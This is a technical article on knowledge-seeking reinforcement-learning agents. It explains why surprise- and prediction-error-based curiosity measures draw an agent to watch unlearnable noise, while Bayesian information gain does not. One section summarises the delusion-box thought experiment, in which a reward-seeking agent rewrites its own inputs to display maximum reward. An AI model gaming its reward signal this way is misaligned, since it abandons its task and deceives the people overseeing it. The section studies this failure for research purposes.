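# Which Information-Gain Measures Make an Agent Seek Unlearnable Noise

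## Knowledge-seeking agents and the problem of noise

A knowledge-seeking agent is an artificial agent whose goal is to learn about its environment. Most learning agents instead try to collect reward, a number supplied from outside that measures success at some task. To replace reward with knowledge, a designer needs a definition of knowledge precise enough for a machine to maximize, and researchers have proposed several. Agents using these definitions all explore in a deterministic environment, but they behave differently when the environment contains a source of pure randomness.

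Suppose a knowledge-seeking agent is in a room with a closed box and a screen of random static. The box holds either a bell or a stone, each with probability one half. At every step the screen shows one of eight patterns, all equally likely regardless of what came before. The agent already knows all of this. If it opens the box, it learns which object is inside, and after that it can learn nothing more from the box. If it watches the screen, it keeps seeing patterns it could not have predicted, but none of them adds to what it knows about the room. An agent that counts unpredictable events as knowledge will stay at the screen, while one that counts changes in its own beliefs will open the box and has no reason to watch the screen.

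### Agents, environments and hypotheses

The formal setting comes from general reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act while assuming as little as possible about their environment. *AIXIjs* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis that accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, describes the setting as a turn-based game. At each step the agent outputs an action, and the environment responds with a percept. The percept is everything the agent receives at that step, such as a camera image or four bits that show which neighbouring tiles are walls. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. The agent never observes the environment's inner state directly, and it cannot count on returning to a situation it has left. Mathematically, an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible percept, given the history and the latest action.

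The agent does not know which rule governs its world. It starts with a set of candidate rules, the model class, and puts a positive weight on each one. The weights add up to one and express how much credence the agent gives to each hypothesis. Write ν for a hypothesis and w(ν) for its weight. To predict the next percept e, the agent averages over all its hypotheses:

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e), summed over every ν in the model class.

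This average, ξ, is the mixture. When the percept arrives, the agent updates its weights by Bayes' rule, which here amounts to one multiplication per hypothesis:

new w(ν) = w(ν) · ν(e) / ξ(e).

The fraction compares the percept's probability under one hypothesis with its average probability under all of them. Hypotheses that made the percept more probable than average gain weight, and the others lose it. The updated weights are the agent's posterior.

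Suppose the agent shakes the box before opening it, and its poor microphone registers a ring with probability 0.9 if the box holds the bell and 0.1 if it holds the stone. The mixture gives a ring probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the microphone registers a ring, the weight on the bell rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9. If the agent then opens the box and finds the stone, the weight on the bell drops to zero, because that percept had probability zero under the bell hypothesis. No later multiplication can raise a weight of zero, which is why the theory requires a starting weight above zero on every hypothesis. Watching the screen doesn't change the weights, because both hypotheses and the mixture give every pattern probability 1/8, so each weight is multiplied by one.

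Model classes vary enormously in size. In one of Aslanides's simulated mazes, the agent knows everything except the location of a reward dispenser, so its class has one hypothesis per tile. The class of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a maximally intelligent agent, contains every computable environment and gives larger weights to those with shorter descriptions. Nobody can run AIXI, because its weights are incomputable. The class has to contain the true environment, whatever its size, and Aslanides calls this the only strong assumption in the setup.

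The remaining component is the planner. A utility function u assigns a number to each history, and the planner picks the action with the highest expected sum of future utility, with a discount factor γ slightly below one so that distant steps count for less:

V(h) = max over actions a of Σ ξ(e | h, a) · [ u(h, a, e) + γ · V(h, a, e) ], summed over percepts e.

Here h is the history so far and V is its value. The planner maximizes over the agent's actions and averages over the environment's responses. It weights those responses by their probability under the mixture ξ, so the agent judges a plan by its current beliefs, which may be wrong. Because it plans ahead, the agent will cross a corridor that offers little utility to reach a room where it expects more.

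A reward-seeking agent fits this scheme if u returns the reward in the latest percept. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) point out in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that their knowledge-seeking agents differ in implementation from the reward-seeking Bayesian agent only in the utility function. The choice of u therefore determines what the agent seeks, and the planner will maximize a poor measure of knowledge as competently as a good one.

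### Entropy and Kullback-Leibler divergence

Two quantities from information theory supply the candidate measures. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

Ent(p) = −Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The static has 3 bits because its eight patterns are equally likely, and a distribution that puts all its probability on one outcome has 0 bits.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

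KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log₂ ( p(x) / q(x) ).

The divergence is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. When the ring moved the agent's weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1), the divergence of the new weights from the old was about 0.53 bits. The entropy of the weights also fell by about 0.53 bits, from 1 to 0.47, but the two figures match exactly only because the starting weights were equal.

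Much of the trouble with noise comes from confusing the entropy of the mixture's prediction for the next percept with the entropy of the weights on the hypotheses. At the screen, the prediction has 3 bits of entropy at every step, while the weights do not change.

Knowledge-seeking agents (KSAs) differ in whether they seek surprise or information gain. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) introduced the surprise-seeking kind. Its two standard versions, Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA, earn more utility from percepts that the mixture made less probable. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still describes them as motivated by "an intrinsic desire for surprise". *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduced KL-KSA, which earns utility from information gain, the drop in the entropy of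 its weights.

### What the agent cannot predict and what it does not know

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) gives the usual definitions of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge about how the environment works, and more data reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the environment, such as sensor noise, and remains even with infinite data.

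The mixture multiplies each hypothesis's weight, w(ν), by the probability that hypothesis assigns, ν(e), and sums the products. Aslanides labels the weight "uncertainty" and the hypothesis's own probability "noise". Before the agent opens the box, the mixture gives "bell" a probability of one half, because two hypotheses share the weight equally and each assigns probability one to its own answer. If the box is replaced with a coin that the agent knows to be fair, the mixture also gives "heads" a probability of one half, but here every hypothesis assigns that probability. An agent whose utility depends only on the mixture's prediction therefore cannot tell the two cases apart.

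If every hypothesis is deterministic, the ambiguity disappears. Each ν(e) is then either zero or one, so a mixture probability strictly between zero and one can only mean that the agent does not yet know which hypothesis is true. Surprise then comes only from ignorance, and an agent that seeks surprise also seeks knowledge. This is why the early theory could use surprise as its measure.

A third case lies between the box and the fair coin. Suppose a bent coin lands heads either 25% or 75% of the time, and the agent gives the two hypotheses equal weight. The agent cannot predict the next flip, and it also does not know the probabilities with which the coin produces its flips (the noise distribution). It can learn these from the flips. A single head raises the weight on "75% heads" from 0.5 to 0.75, and after a few hundred flips the agent will almost certainly know which way the coin is bent.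 It still cannot predict the next flip, which carries about 0.81 bits of entropy, but it has nothing left to learn about the coin.

Being unable to predict a source's next output is therefore different from not knowing its distribution, and either can occur without the other. The agent can't predict the static in the room, but it knew the probabilities from the start. A real television tuned to no channel would begin more like the bent coin, because an agent that has never seen static has to learn its statistics. Noise is unlearnable in the sense that watching it never makes the next pattern predictable, though an agent can often learn its distribution quite well.

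### Why build an agent that seeks knowledge

In 2011, Orseau wanted to design an agent that did not depend on a reward signal. He argued that agents like AIXI cannot be called fully autonomous because they rely heavily on rewards that a "teacher" must define. His agent's goal was to explore its entire world optimally.

An agent can also take control of its reward signal. In the same year, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* studied this with a thought experiment called the delusion box, a device that sits between the environment and the agent's inputs and rewrites those inputs with any program the agent chooses. The reward-seeking agent programs the device to show the maximum reward at every step. It does so at the latest once its probability that the device exists exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it could expect without the device. For r = 0.5,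 this threshold is two thirds. An agent with a fixed goal makes the device display the observations that count as success, and an agent that earns utility for correct predictions makes it display something trivially predictable.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the device because it wrote the program, so it learns nothing new about the rest of the world from the output. It does better by exploring the parts of the environment it does not yet understand. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent will not use the device consistently. They present this as a "statement" supported by "arguments", a looser standard than a theorem. Their arguments cover an idealized agent that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

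In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said more generally that an agent cannot fake knowledge by manipulating its environment, because it already knows whatever it would put there. He was not fully sure, but thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function with this property. He also saw an advantage over reward-seeking agents, which have to divide their time between using what they know and looking for something better. An agent whose goal is to explore does not face that conflict.

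Noise undermines both advantages. The argument about the delusion box assumes a deterministic program whose output the agent can work out beforehand. The output of a random source can't be worked out beforehand, so an agent that counts unpredictability as knowledge can get an endless supply of it from static, much as the reward-seeker gets endless reward from its rewired inputs. Orseau conceded this in the interview, saying that his 2011 agent works only for deterministic environments and may "stare at a detuned TV screen forever", behaviour that one could well regard as self-delusion. A reward-seeking agent with a curiosity bonus also has its task reward to draw it away from the screen, but a pure knowledge-seeker has only its measure of knowledge. If that measure is highest at the screen, the agent stays there and stops exploring, even though exploration was the whole purpose of the design.

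Researchers who train agents with neural networks ran into the same failure, which they call the noisy-TV problem. Hou and colleagues distinguish two forms of it: the television may already be on somewhere in the environment, or the agent may hold the remote control and produce fresh noise whenever it presses a button. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) demonstrated the second form in a 3D navigation task. Each agent earned an intrinsic reward, one it computes for itself, equal to its prediction error. The researchers observed that an agent that is itself the source of randomness can keep rewarding itself without making any progress.

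### Proofs, simulations and trained networks

Three bodies of evidence bear on which measures lead an agent to the screen, and they support different kinds of conclusion.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, report that an entropy-seeking agent and an information-seeking agent are both strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. This means that, with probability one, the gap between the value the agent achieves and the best achievable value shrinks to zero over time. The result does not bound how long this takes. It also measures value by the agent's own utility function, so an agent rewarded for surprise could be optimal and learn nothing. Because it covers only deterministic environments, it does not apply to noise. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter treat countable classes of stochastic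 environments and show that KL-KSA "does not consider noise to be information".

Simulations with explicit Bayesian agents show how the agents behave over a few hundred steps, which the proofs don't establish. Aslanides and colleagues placed their agents in small grid mazes, updated the weights by Bayes' rule, and averaged over 50 runs. The updating in such a simulation can be exact, but the planning is approximate, because their planner samples possible futures and looks only six steps ahead. The mazes also have to be small. A list of every 6 × 6 maze with two types of tile would contain 2³⁶ hypotheses, about 70 billion, so the researchers gave the agent a much shorter list that included the truth or something close to it. A clean result in such a maze shows that the measure works when the agent has suitable hypotheses and updates its beliefs correctly.

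In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network predicts the next image, and the agent usually has no explicit set of weighted hypotheses from which to compute an information gain. Designers use a substitute, such as the size of the prediction error or the disagreement among several networks. Experiments with these agents show whether resistance to noise survives the substitution, in environments much closer to the ones people care about. The results are harder to interpret, because when an agent ends up at the television, the fault may lie in the measure, the estimate of it, or the training, and a single failed run can't show which. Some results are clearer. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested a curiosity reward that Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 and reports "complete failure in the presence of noise". Hou and colleagues reviewed more recent methods that try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.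 They found that most need either strong prior assumptions about the environment or massive amounts of data before they filter noise reliably, and that until then noise dominates what the agent explores.

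## Objectives that reward surprise: Shannon, Square and squared prediction error

Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA both start from ξ(e), the mixture's probability for the percept e that arrived, but they convert it into utility differently:

Shannon-KSA: u(e) = −log₂ ξ(e)

Square-KSA: u(e) = −ξ(e)

If the agent was certain of the percept, ξ(e) is 1 and the utility is at its minimum, which is 0 bits under Shannon and −1 under Square. A percept with probability 1/8 has a utility of 3 bits under Shannon and −1/8 under Square. Square-KSA's utility is never positive, but this doesn't affect its choices, because the planner only compares totals, and adding 1 to the utility of every step would raise them all equally.

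The planner averages these utilities over the possible percepts, which gives:

Expected Shannon utility = Σ ξ(e) · (−log₂ ξ(e)) = Ent(ξ)

Expected Square utility = Σ ξ(e) · (−ξ(e)) = −Σ ξ(e)²

Aslanides and colleagues say the agents are named after these expressions, since one is Shannon's formula for entropy and the other is a sum of squares. Both agents' expected utility is highest when the mixture spreads its probability evenly. With n equally likely percepts, it is log₂ n for Shannon-KSA and −1/n for Square-KSA. The sum of squares is the probability that two independent draws from the mixture would give the same percept, so Square-KSA prefers situations in which two draws would rarely match.

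Square-KSA's name makes it easy to confuse with squared prediction error, a common reward for curious agents built from neural networks. Square-KSA squares the probabilities of percepts and does not depend on their content. Squared prediction error is the squared distance between the number the agent predicted and the number it observed, so it depends heavily on the size of those numbers.

An early form of the Square utility appears in Ring and Orseau's work on the delusion box. Their agent's utility is minus the probability of its whole history, counted only at one step a fixed distance in the future. Aslanides's version counts minus the probability of each percept, at every step. The two versions can value the same experience differently because the first multiplies the percepts' probabilities and the second adds them. Two percepts of probability 1/8 each give a total of −1/4 if scored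 separately but −1/64 if scored together. Shannon-KSA gives 6 bits either way, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

### Why surprise works when every hypothesis is deterministic

Ring and Orseau's environments are deterministic programs, so each hypothesis either predicts a percept with certainty or rules it out. ξ(e) is therefore the total weight on the hypotheses that predicted e, which are the ones that survive when e arrives. Its expected value is the share of its current belief that the agent expects to survive the next percept. Square-KSA minimizes this share, so it chooses the action that it expects to rule out the most weight. Ring and Orseau describe this as "discarding as many inconsistent environments as possible".

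Shannon-KSA's utility has an even closer link to learning. When the hypotheses are deterministic, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of every surviving hypothesis by 1/ξ(e). The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new weights from the old ones is the average of log₂(new weight / old weight) under the new weights. Since that ratio is 1/ξ(e) for every survivor, the divergence is log₂(1/ξ(e)), which is exactly the Shannon utility. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) accordingly states that the entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents have the same value function for classes of deterministic environments.

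The two agents can still disagree about which experiment to run first. For example, they might have ten equally weighted deterministic hypotheses and two tests. The even test has two possible results, and five hypotheses predict each. The uneven test has four possible results. Seven hypotheses predict the same result, and the other three each predict a different one of the remaining results.

- Shannon-KSA expects 1 bit from the even test and about 1.36 bits from the uneven test, so it runs the uneven test.
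- Square-KSA expects −0.50 from the even test and −0.52 from the uneven test, so it runs the even test.

The even test always leaves five hypotheses standing, while the uneven test leaves 5.2 on average. Shannon-KSA still chooses the uneven test because it has a 30% chance of identifying the true hypothesis immediately. The agent learns something from either test, so the disagreement is only about the order in which it learns.

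According to Aslanides, who credits the result to Orseau, both Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA are strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic environments. Orseau's original abstract limits the claim to "a class of horizon functions", meaning certain rules for weighting future steps, and the 2014 journal version keeps this restriction. Optimality here is defined by each agent's own utility, but in deterministic environments the Shannon utility is an amount of information, so an agent that does as well as possible on it also gathers information as well as possible.

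An agent that seeks surprise also has no interest in places where learning is impossible. In his interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau contrasted it with an agent that tries to become good at predicting its future. The predicting agent might jump into a trap where every observation is the same whatever it does, because its predictions there would be perfect. In such a trap, ξ(e) is 1 at every step, so Shannon-KSA earns 0 bits and Square-KSA earns −1, the lowest possible value for each.

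Orseau also suspected that KL-KSA would behave better than his 2011 agent even in deterministic environments, because it would not stay with one source of information for too long. If the Shannon and information-gain values coincide in those environments, any difference would have to come from the Square utility or from how the 2011 agent weights future steps.

### An environment that may stop

The argument for the deterministic case implicitly assumes that the probabilities of the possible percepts add up to one. A mixture over all computer programs violates this assumption, because some programs print a few symbols and then never print anything again. The mixture assigns some probability to this outcome, so the probabilities of the percepts add up to less than one. Mathematicians call such an assignment a semimeasure.

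In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter show how a semimeasure can mislead an entropy-seeking agent. Their agent looks one step ahead and chooses between two actions, α and β. It gives equal weight to two hypotheses:

| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| α | percept 0 with probability 0.1, otherwise the environment ends | percept 1 with probability 0.1, otherwise the environment ends |
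| β | percept 0 with probability 0.5, otherwise the environment ends | percept 0 with probability 0.5, otherwise the environment ends |

Only α can distinguish the hypotheses. After α, the mixture gives each percept a probability of 0.05, so the entropy formula yields 2 × 0.05 × log₂ 20, or about 0.432 bits. After β, the mixture gives percept 0 a probability of 0.5, so the formula yields 0.5 × log₂ 2, or 0.5 bits. The agent chooses β because its entropy value is higher, and so learns nothing about which hypothesis is true.

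Leike and Hutter's remedy is to normalize the mixture by rescaling the percept probabilities so that they add up to one. Each percept then has probability one half after α, so the entropy is 1 bit. Percept 0 is certain after β, so the entropy is 0 bits and the agent chooses α. Normalizing has little downside in theory, because the normalized form of Solomonoff's prior, a standard weighting over all programs, predicts as well as the original, and a computer can still approximate it with successively better guesses.

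Leike and Hutter count both hypotheses as deterministic because neither can return more than one percept for a given action. But whether the environment continues is still random, and after β both hypotheses assign the same probability to its continuing. The half bit that draws the agent to β therefore comes entirely from a random event whose probability the agent already knows, so the agent is choosing noise over knowledge. Treating "the environment ends" as a third percept makes the problem worse, since α then has an entropy of about 0.57 bits and β a full bit.

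### The tile and the box

When hypotheses can be stochastic, ξ(e) no longer measures how much of the agent's belief survives the observation e. If a known random source emits a symbol with probability 1/8, the symbol rules out no hypotheses, but an agent that looks only at the probability scores it as if it had ruled out seven eighths of its beliefs.

The room from the introduction shows the cost of this mistake. Let a floor tile with eight equally likely symbols take the place of the screen, and leave the box as it was. The expected utilities are:

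| Agent | Tile, every look | Box, first look | Box, every later look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon-KSA | 3 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Square-KSA | −1/8 | −1/2 | −1 |

Both agents prefer the tile to the unopened box, and this preference never changes because the tile stays the same however often they look at it. With a discount factor of 0.99, Shannon-KSA expects a total of 300 bits from staying at the tile forever and 298 bits from opening the box once and then returning. For Square-KSA, the totals are −12.5 and −12.875. Both agents therefore avoid opening the box, even though doing so would resolve the only uncertainty in the room. Information gain ranks the options in the opposite order, with one bit for the unopened box and zero for the tile.

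Ring and Orseau's version of the Square utility leads to the same choice. Over six steps, a history spent entirely at the tile has probability 1/262,144, while a history with one look in the box has probability 1/65,536. The utility is higher for less probable histories, so the agent leaves the box shut.

How much of the world the agent ignores depends on the entropy of the noise. Aslanides describes a generator that draws uniformly from so many percepts, each very improbable, that watching it has more utility than exploring everything else. If a fair coin replaced the tile, watching it would only tie with opening the box. A heavily biased source, which shows one symbol 99% of the time, has an entropy of about 0.08 bits. Shannon-KSA would open the box first, learn what it can, and then settle at the biased source, because 0.08 bits per look is more than the zero it would then get from the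 box.

The problem remains in a larger world, because any finite world contains a finite amount to learn. In a deterministic 6 × 6 maze where each tile is independently a wall or a floor with equal probability, learning the whole maze gives Shannon-KSA 36 bits. Looking at the random tile twelve times gives the same 36 bits, and every further look adds three more. The agent may still explore while a step into the maze is expected to yield more than three bits, but eventually no such steps remain.

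### Squared prediction error

Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA need a probability for every possible percept. A simpler curious agent predicts a number, or a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel. Its reward is the squared difference between its prediction f and its observation x, (x − f)². It uses no explicit set of hypotheses and no mixture.

The expected reward splits into two parts. Let m be the true average of x. The error x − f equals (x − m) + (m − f), and squaring this sum gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero, because x falls above and below its own mean by equal amounts on average, which leaves:

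expected squared error = variance of x + (m − f)²

The variance measures the noise in the source. The second term is the square of the bias, which is the gap between the agent's prediction and the best possible one. Learning moves f towards m and removes the bias, but it does not change the variance.

Suppose the bent coin from the introduction lands heads 75% of the time, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0. An agent that starts by predicting 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25, of which 0.1875 comes from the variance and 0.0625 from the bias. As the agent watches more flips, its prediction rises to 0.75 and the bias disappears. The expected reward falls to 0.1875 and stays there, although the agent has nothing left to learn. With a fair coin, the prediction of 0.5 is right from the start, and the reward is 0.25 on every flip.

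The reward also depends on how the signal represents the coin. If heads is a white pixel with value 255 and tails is a black one with value 0, the best prediction is 127.5 and the permanent error is 127.5², or about 16,256. The coin is as random as before and the agent knows as much about it, but the reward is 65,025 times larger. The same effect appears with the eight-symbol tile:

| Random source | Values in the signal | Entropy per look | Squared error after learning |
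|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 or 1 | 1 bit | 0.25 |
| Fair coin | 0 or 255 | 1 bit | 16,256.25 |
| Eight symbols | 0, 1, 2, … 7 | 3 bits | 5.25 |
| Eight symbols | 0, 0.01, 0.02, … 0.07 | 3 bits | 0.000525 |
| Eight symbols | eight lamps, one lit (1) and the rest dark (0) | 3 bits | 0.875 |

Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so Shannon-KSA would treat all three versions of the tile alike. An agent rewarded for squared prediction error can rank a coin above or below the tile, depending on the units.

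If the agent predicts each lamp's brightness by the probability that it will light up, the expected squared error summed over the lamps is 1 − Σ ξ(e)². This is exactly one more than Square-KSA's expected utility, so squared prediction error and the Square objective rank all options identically. They match because every symbol has its own lamp, which makes any two symbols equally far apart. The match fails for camera images, where some pairs of percepts are much further apart than others.

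Coding also determines whether the agent learns anything before it settles on the noise. If the bell and the stone are coded as 0 and 1, the unopened box has an expected squared error of 0.25. When the tile's symbols run from 0 to 7, the agent stays at the tile and never opens the box. When they run from 0 to 0.07, the agent opens the box first. It then predicts the box perfectly and earns nothing from it, while the tile still earns 0.000525 per look. The agent ends up at the tile in both cases, because once it has learned everything predictable, only noise leaves an error.

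A designer could rescale the signal to shrink the noise, but would need to know beforehand which part is noise. Rescaling every value by the same factor scales all the rewards equally, so the agent's preferences don't change.

### How large the utility can become

The Shannon utility, −log₂ ξ(e), grows without limit as ξ(e) approaches zero, whereas the Square utility, −ξ(e), never exceeds zero. Aslanides defines a utility agent as one with a bounded utility function, so Shannon-KSA doesn't strictly satisfy his definition. He plots both utilities and finds them roughly the same between ξ(e) = 0.5 and ξ(e) = 1, apart from a constant. They diverge for rare events. For example, a percept with a probability of one in a million gives Shannon-KSA a utility of about 20 bits. Square-KSA's utility is almost the same for that percept as for one with a probability of one in a thousand.

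Aslanides writes that Shannon-KSA "loves rare events, and the rarer the better". This is true of a percept that has already arrived, but the planner weights each percept's utility by its probability. A single one-in-a-million percept adds only about 0.00002 bits to the expected utility of an action, so the agent won't wait beside a predictable machine for a remote chance of seeing one. Many improbable percepts together, however, can add up to a large expected utility. A tile with 1,024 equally likely symbols has an expected utility of 10 bits per look, and a tile with about a million has 20. For any fixed set of n percepts the expected utility cannot exceed log₂ n, but the definition doesn't limit n.

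Square-KSA responds much less to richer noise. Its expected utility rises from −0.125 with eight symbols to about −0.001 with 1,024, and no random source can exceed the utility of a fully predictable place by more than 1 per step. Squared prediction error is limited by the range of the signal. If predictions and observations both lie between 0 and 255, the error for one pixel is at most 255², or 65,025. If the agent adds up the errors instead of averaging them, the total also grows with the number of pixels. A screen of 10,000 independent black-or-white pixels leaves an average error of 16,256 per pixel but a total of about 163 million.

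A limit on utility per step does not limit how long the agent stays. At every step, the eight-symbol tile gives Square-KSA 3/8 more utility than an unopened box and 7/8 more than an opened one.

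## Why Bayesian information gain is zero on noise that is already understood

Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA score a percept by the probability ξ(e) that the mixture gave it. KL-KSA scores the percept by its effect on the agent's beliefs. Write w for the weights on the hypotheses before the percept, and w(·|e) for the weights after the agent has updated on e. The information gain is the drop in the entropy of the weights:

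IG(e) = Ent(w) − Ent(w(·|e))

The agent has to act before it sees the percept, so its planner uses the expected gain, which averages IG(e) over the possible percepts with the mixture's probabilities:

expected gain = Ent(w) − Σ ξ(e) · Ent(w(·|e))

The role of noise is hard to see in this form of information gain. With a few lines of algebra, we can rewrite it in terms of predictions, and known noise then cancels out.

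### From a drop in entropy to a gap between predictions

Start with the second term. By Bayes' rule, ξ(e) · w(ν|e) equals w(ν) · ν(e), so writing out the entropy gives:

Σ ξ(e) · Ent(w(·|e)) = −Σ Σ w(ν) · ν(e) · log₂ w(ν|e), summed over percepts and hypotheses.

The first term, Ent(w), contains no percepts. But the probabilities that a hypothesis assigns to the percepts add up to one, so multiplying by them and summing changes nothing:

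Ent(w) = −Σ Σ w(ν) · ν(e) · log₂ w(ν)

Subtracting one line from the other leaves the logarithm of a ratio, w(ν|e) / w(ν). Bayes' rule makes that ratio equal to ν(e) / ξ(e), so:

expected gain = Σ w(ν) · Σ ν(e) · log₂ ( ν(e) / ξ(e) ) = Σ w(ν) · KL(ν‖ξ)

Each divergence measures how far the mixture's prediction would be from the truth if that hypothesis were true. The expected gain is the average of these divergences, weighted by the agent's belief in each hypothesis.

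The weights in this sum are the agent's beliefs before the percept arrives. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) states the identity with these weights. They can't be the beliefs after the percept, because the formula has already averaged over every possible percept e. Aslanides and colleagues call the sum "posterior weighted" and print each weight with a subscript e, but the weights are a posterior only with respect to the earlier history.

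Splitting the logarithm gives a second form, which statisticians call the mutual information between percept and hypothesis:

expected gain = Ent(ξ) − Σ w(ν) · Ent(ν)

Ent(ξ) is Shannon-KSA's expected utility. KL-KSA subtracts from it the average randomness that would remain if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. When every hypothesis is deterministic, the subtracted term is zero, so the two agents coincide.

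### The condition for a gain of zero

A Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative. The proof uses the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Put x = ξ(e)/ν(e) and sum over the percepts that ν considers possible:

−ln 2 · KL(ν‖ξ) = Σ ν(e) · ln ( ξ(e) / ν(e) ) ≤ Σ ( ξ(e) − ν(e) ) ≤ 0

The divergence is zero only if ξ(e) = ν(e) for every percept e with ν(e) > 0. These probabilities sum to one, so ξ assigns probability zero to every other percept, and the two distributions are identical.

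The expected gain is a weighted sum of such divergences. No term is negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero, which means that every hypothesis with positive weight predicts exactly what ξ predicts. Conversely, if those hypotheses all agree, ξ is an average of identical distributions and every divergence is zero. The expected gain from an action is therefore zero exactly when all the hypotheses the agent still believes possible assign the same probabilities to the next percept. This condition doesn't depend on how random the percept is.

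Under this condition ν(e)/ξ(e) is 1 for every percept, so no percept changes the weights. A single observation of a source the agent already understands therefore gives it no information gain, however improbable the symbol. If its hypotheses disagreed about the symbol probabilities, as they do for the bent coin, the expected gain would be positive.

For a plan that lasts several steps, the expected gain is zero only if the hypotheses assign the same probabilities to whole sequences of percepts. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses about a tile with eight symbols. Under one, every look is independent, and under the other, the first symbol is random and every later look repeats it. Both give each symbol a probability of 1/8 on the first look, so that look has no expected gain. On the second look, the mixture's prediction has an entropy of about 2.22 bits, while the hypotheses'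 own predictions average 1.5 bits. The second look therefore has an expected gain of about 0.72 bits, and an agent that plans two steps ahead will count it.

### The tile and the box again

The table below gives the two entropies for the room with the tile and the box. The last row is for the poor microphone from the introduction, which is right nine times in ten.

| Option | Entropy of the mixture's prediction | Average entropy of the hypotheses | Expected gain |
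|---|---|---|---|
| Tile, every look | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Box, first look | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Box, every later look | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Shaking the unopened box once | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

With a discount factor of 0.99, opening the box immediately is worth 1 bit, and opening it after one look at the tile is worth 0.99 bits, so KL-KSA opens it immediately. It doesn't use the microphone either, because shaking the box leaves 0.47 bits to learn, so shaking and then opening is worth 0.53 + 0.99 × 0.47, or about 0.995 bits.

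Once the box is open, every action in the room has a gain of zero, so the agent is indifferent among them. It might well spend the rest of its time at the tile, because the measure doesn't penalize watching noise. That does no harm in this room, since by then the agent has learned everything there is to learn.

The discount makes the order of events matter. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* instead gives the agent a finite lifetime and adds up the information gained over that lifetime. Then looking at the tile a hundred times before opening the box is worth the same as opening the box first, provided the lifetime is long enough.

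Information gain also corrects the agent's choice in the example where the environment may stop, in which the entropy-seeking agent chose the uninformative action β. If "the environment ends" counts as a third percept, α has a mixture entropy of 0.57 bits and an average hypothesis entropy of 0.47 bits, so its gain is 0.1 bits. For β, both entropies are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. The information-seeking agent therefore chooses α, the only action that can distinguish the hypotheses.

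### A percept can leave the agent less certain

The expected gain is never negative, but a single percept can produce a negative gain. Suppose one ring has raised the agent's weight on the bell to 0.9, and the agent shakes the box again. If the microphone stays silent, the two results cancel out and the weights return to one half each. The entropy of the weights rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so the information gain is −0.53 bits, although the silence was useful evidence.

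A second way to score the percept is the divergence of the new weights from the old ones, KL(w(·|e)‖w), which Cohen and colleagues use as their definition of information gain. It measures how far the beliefs moved, whether they became sharper or vaguer, and so it is never negative. For the second shake, the two scores are:

| Result of the second shake | Probability | Weight on the bell afterwards | Drop in entropy | Divergence of new weights from old |
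|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.82 | 0.988 | 0.37 bits | 0.10 bits |
| Silence | 0.18 | 0.5 | −0.53 bits | 0.74 bits |
| Average | | | 0.21 bits | 0.21 bits |

The two scores differ for every result, but their averages are equal because averaging the divergence over percepts gives the same double sum as the derivation above. A planner that works with expectations will therefore choose the same actions under either definition. The choice does matter for an agent that receives its reward after each percept. If the reward is the drop in entropy, such an agent would lose reward for discovering that it had been overconfident, while with the divergence it would get more reward from the silence than from the ring.

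The average weight on the bell after the second shake is 0.82 × 0.988 + 0.18 × 0.5, which is 0.9, the same as before that shake. A Bayesian agent can expect its beliefs to change but cannot predict the direction, because if it could, it would already have changed them.

### Earlier versions of the measure

The idea is much older than KL-KSA. In 1956 Dennis Lindley proposed, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, to value an experiment by the expected drop in the entropy of the experimenter's beliefs about an unknown quantity. He proved that this value is never negative and is zero only when the distribution of results doesn't depend on the unknown quantity, which is the condition derived above.

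In 1995 Jan Storck, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber applied the idea to reinforcement learning in non-deterministic environments. Their learner estimated how likely each action was to lead to each state, and its reward was the change in those estimates. A transition that stayed random would give no more reward once the estimates had settled. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) groups this learner with KL-KSA because both maximize the information gained about a probability distribution over environments.

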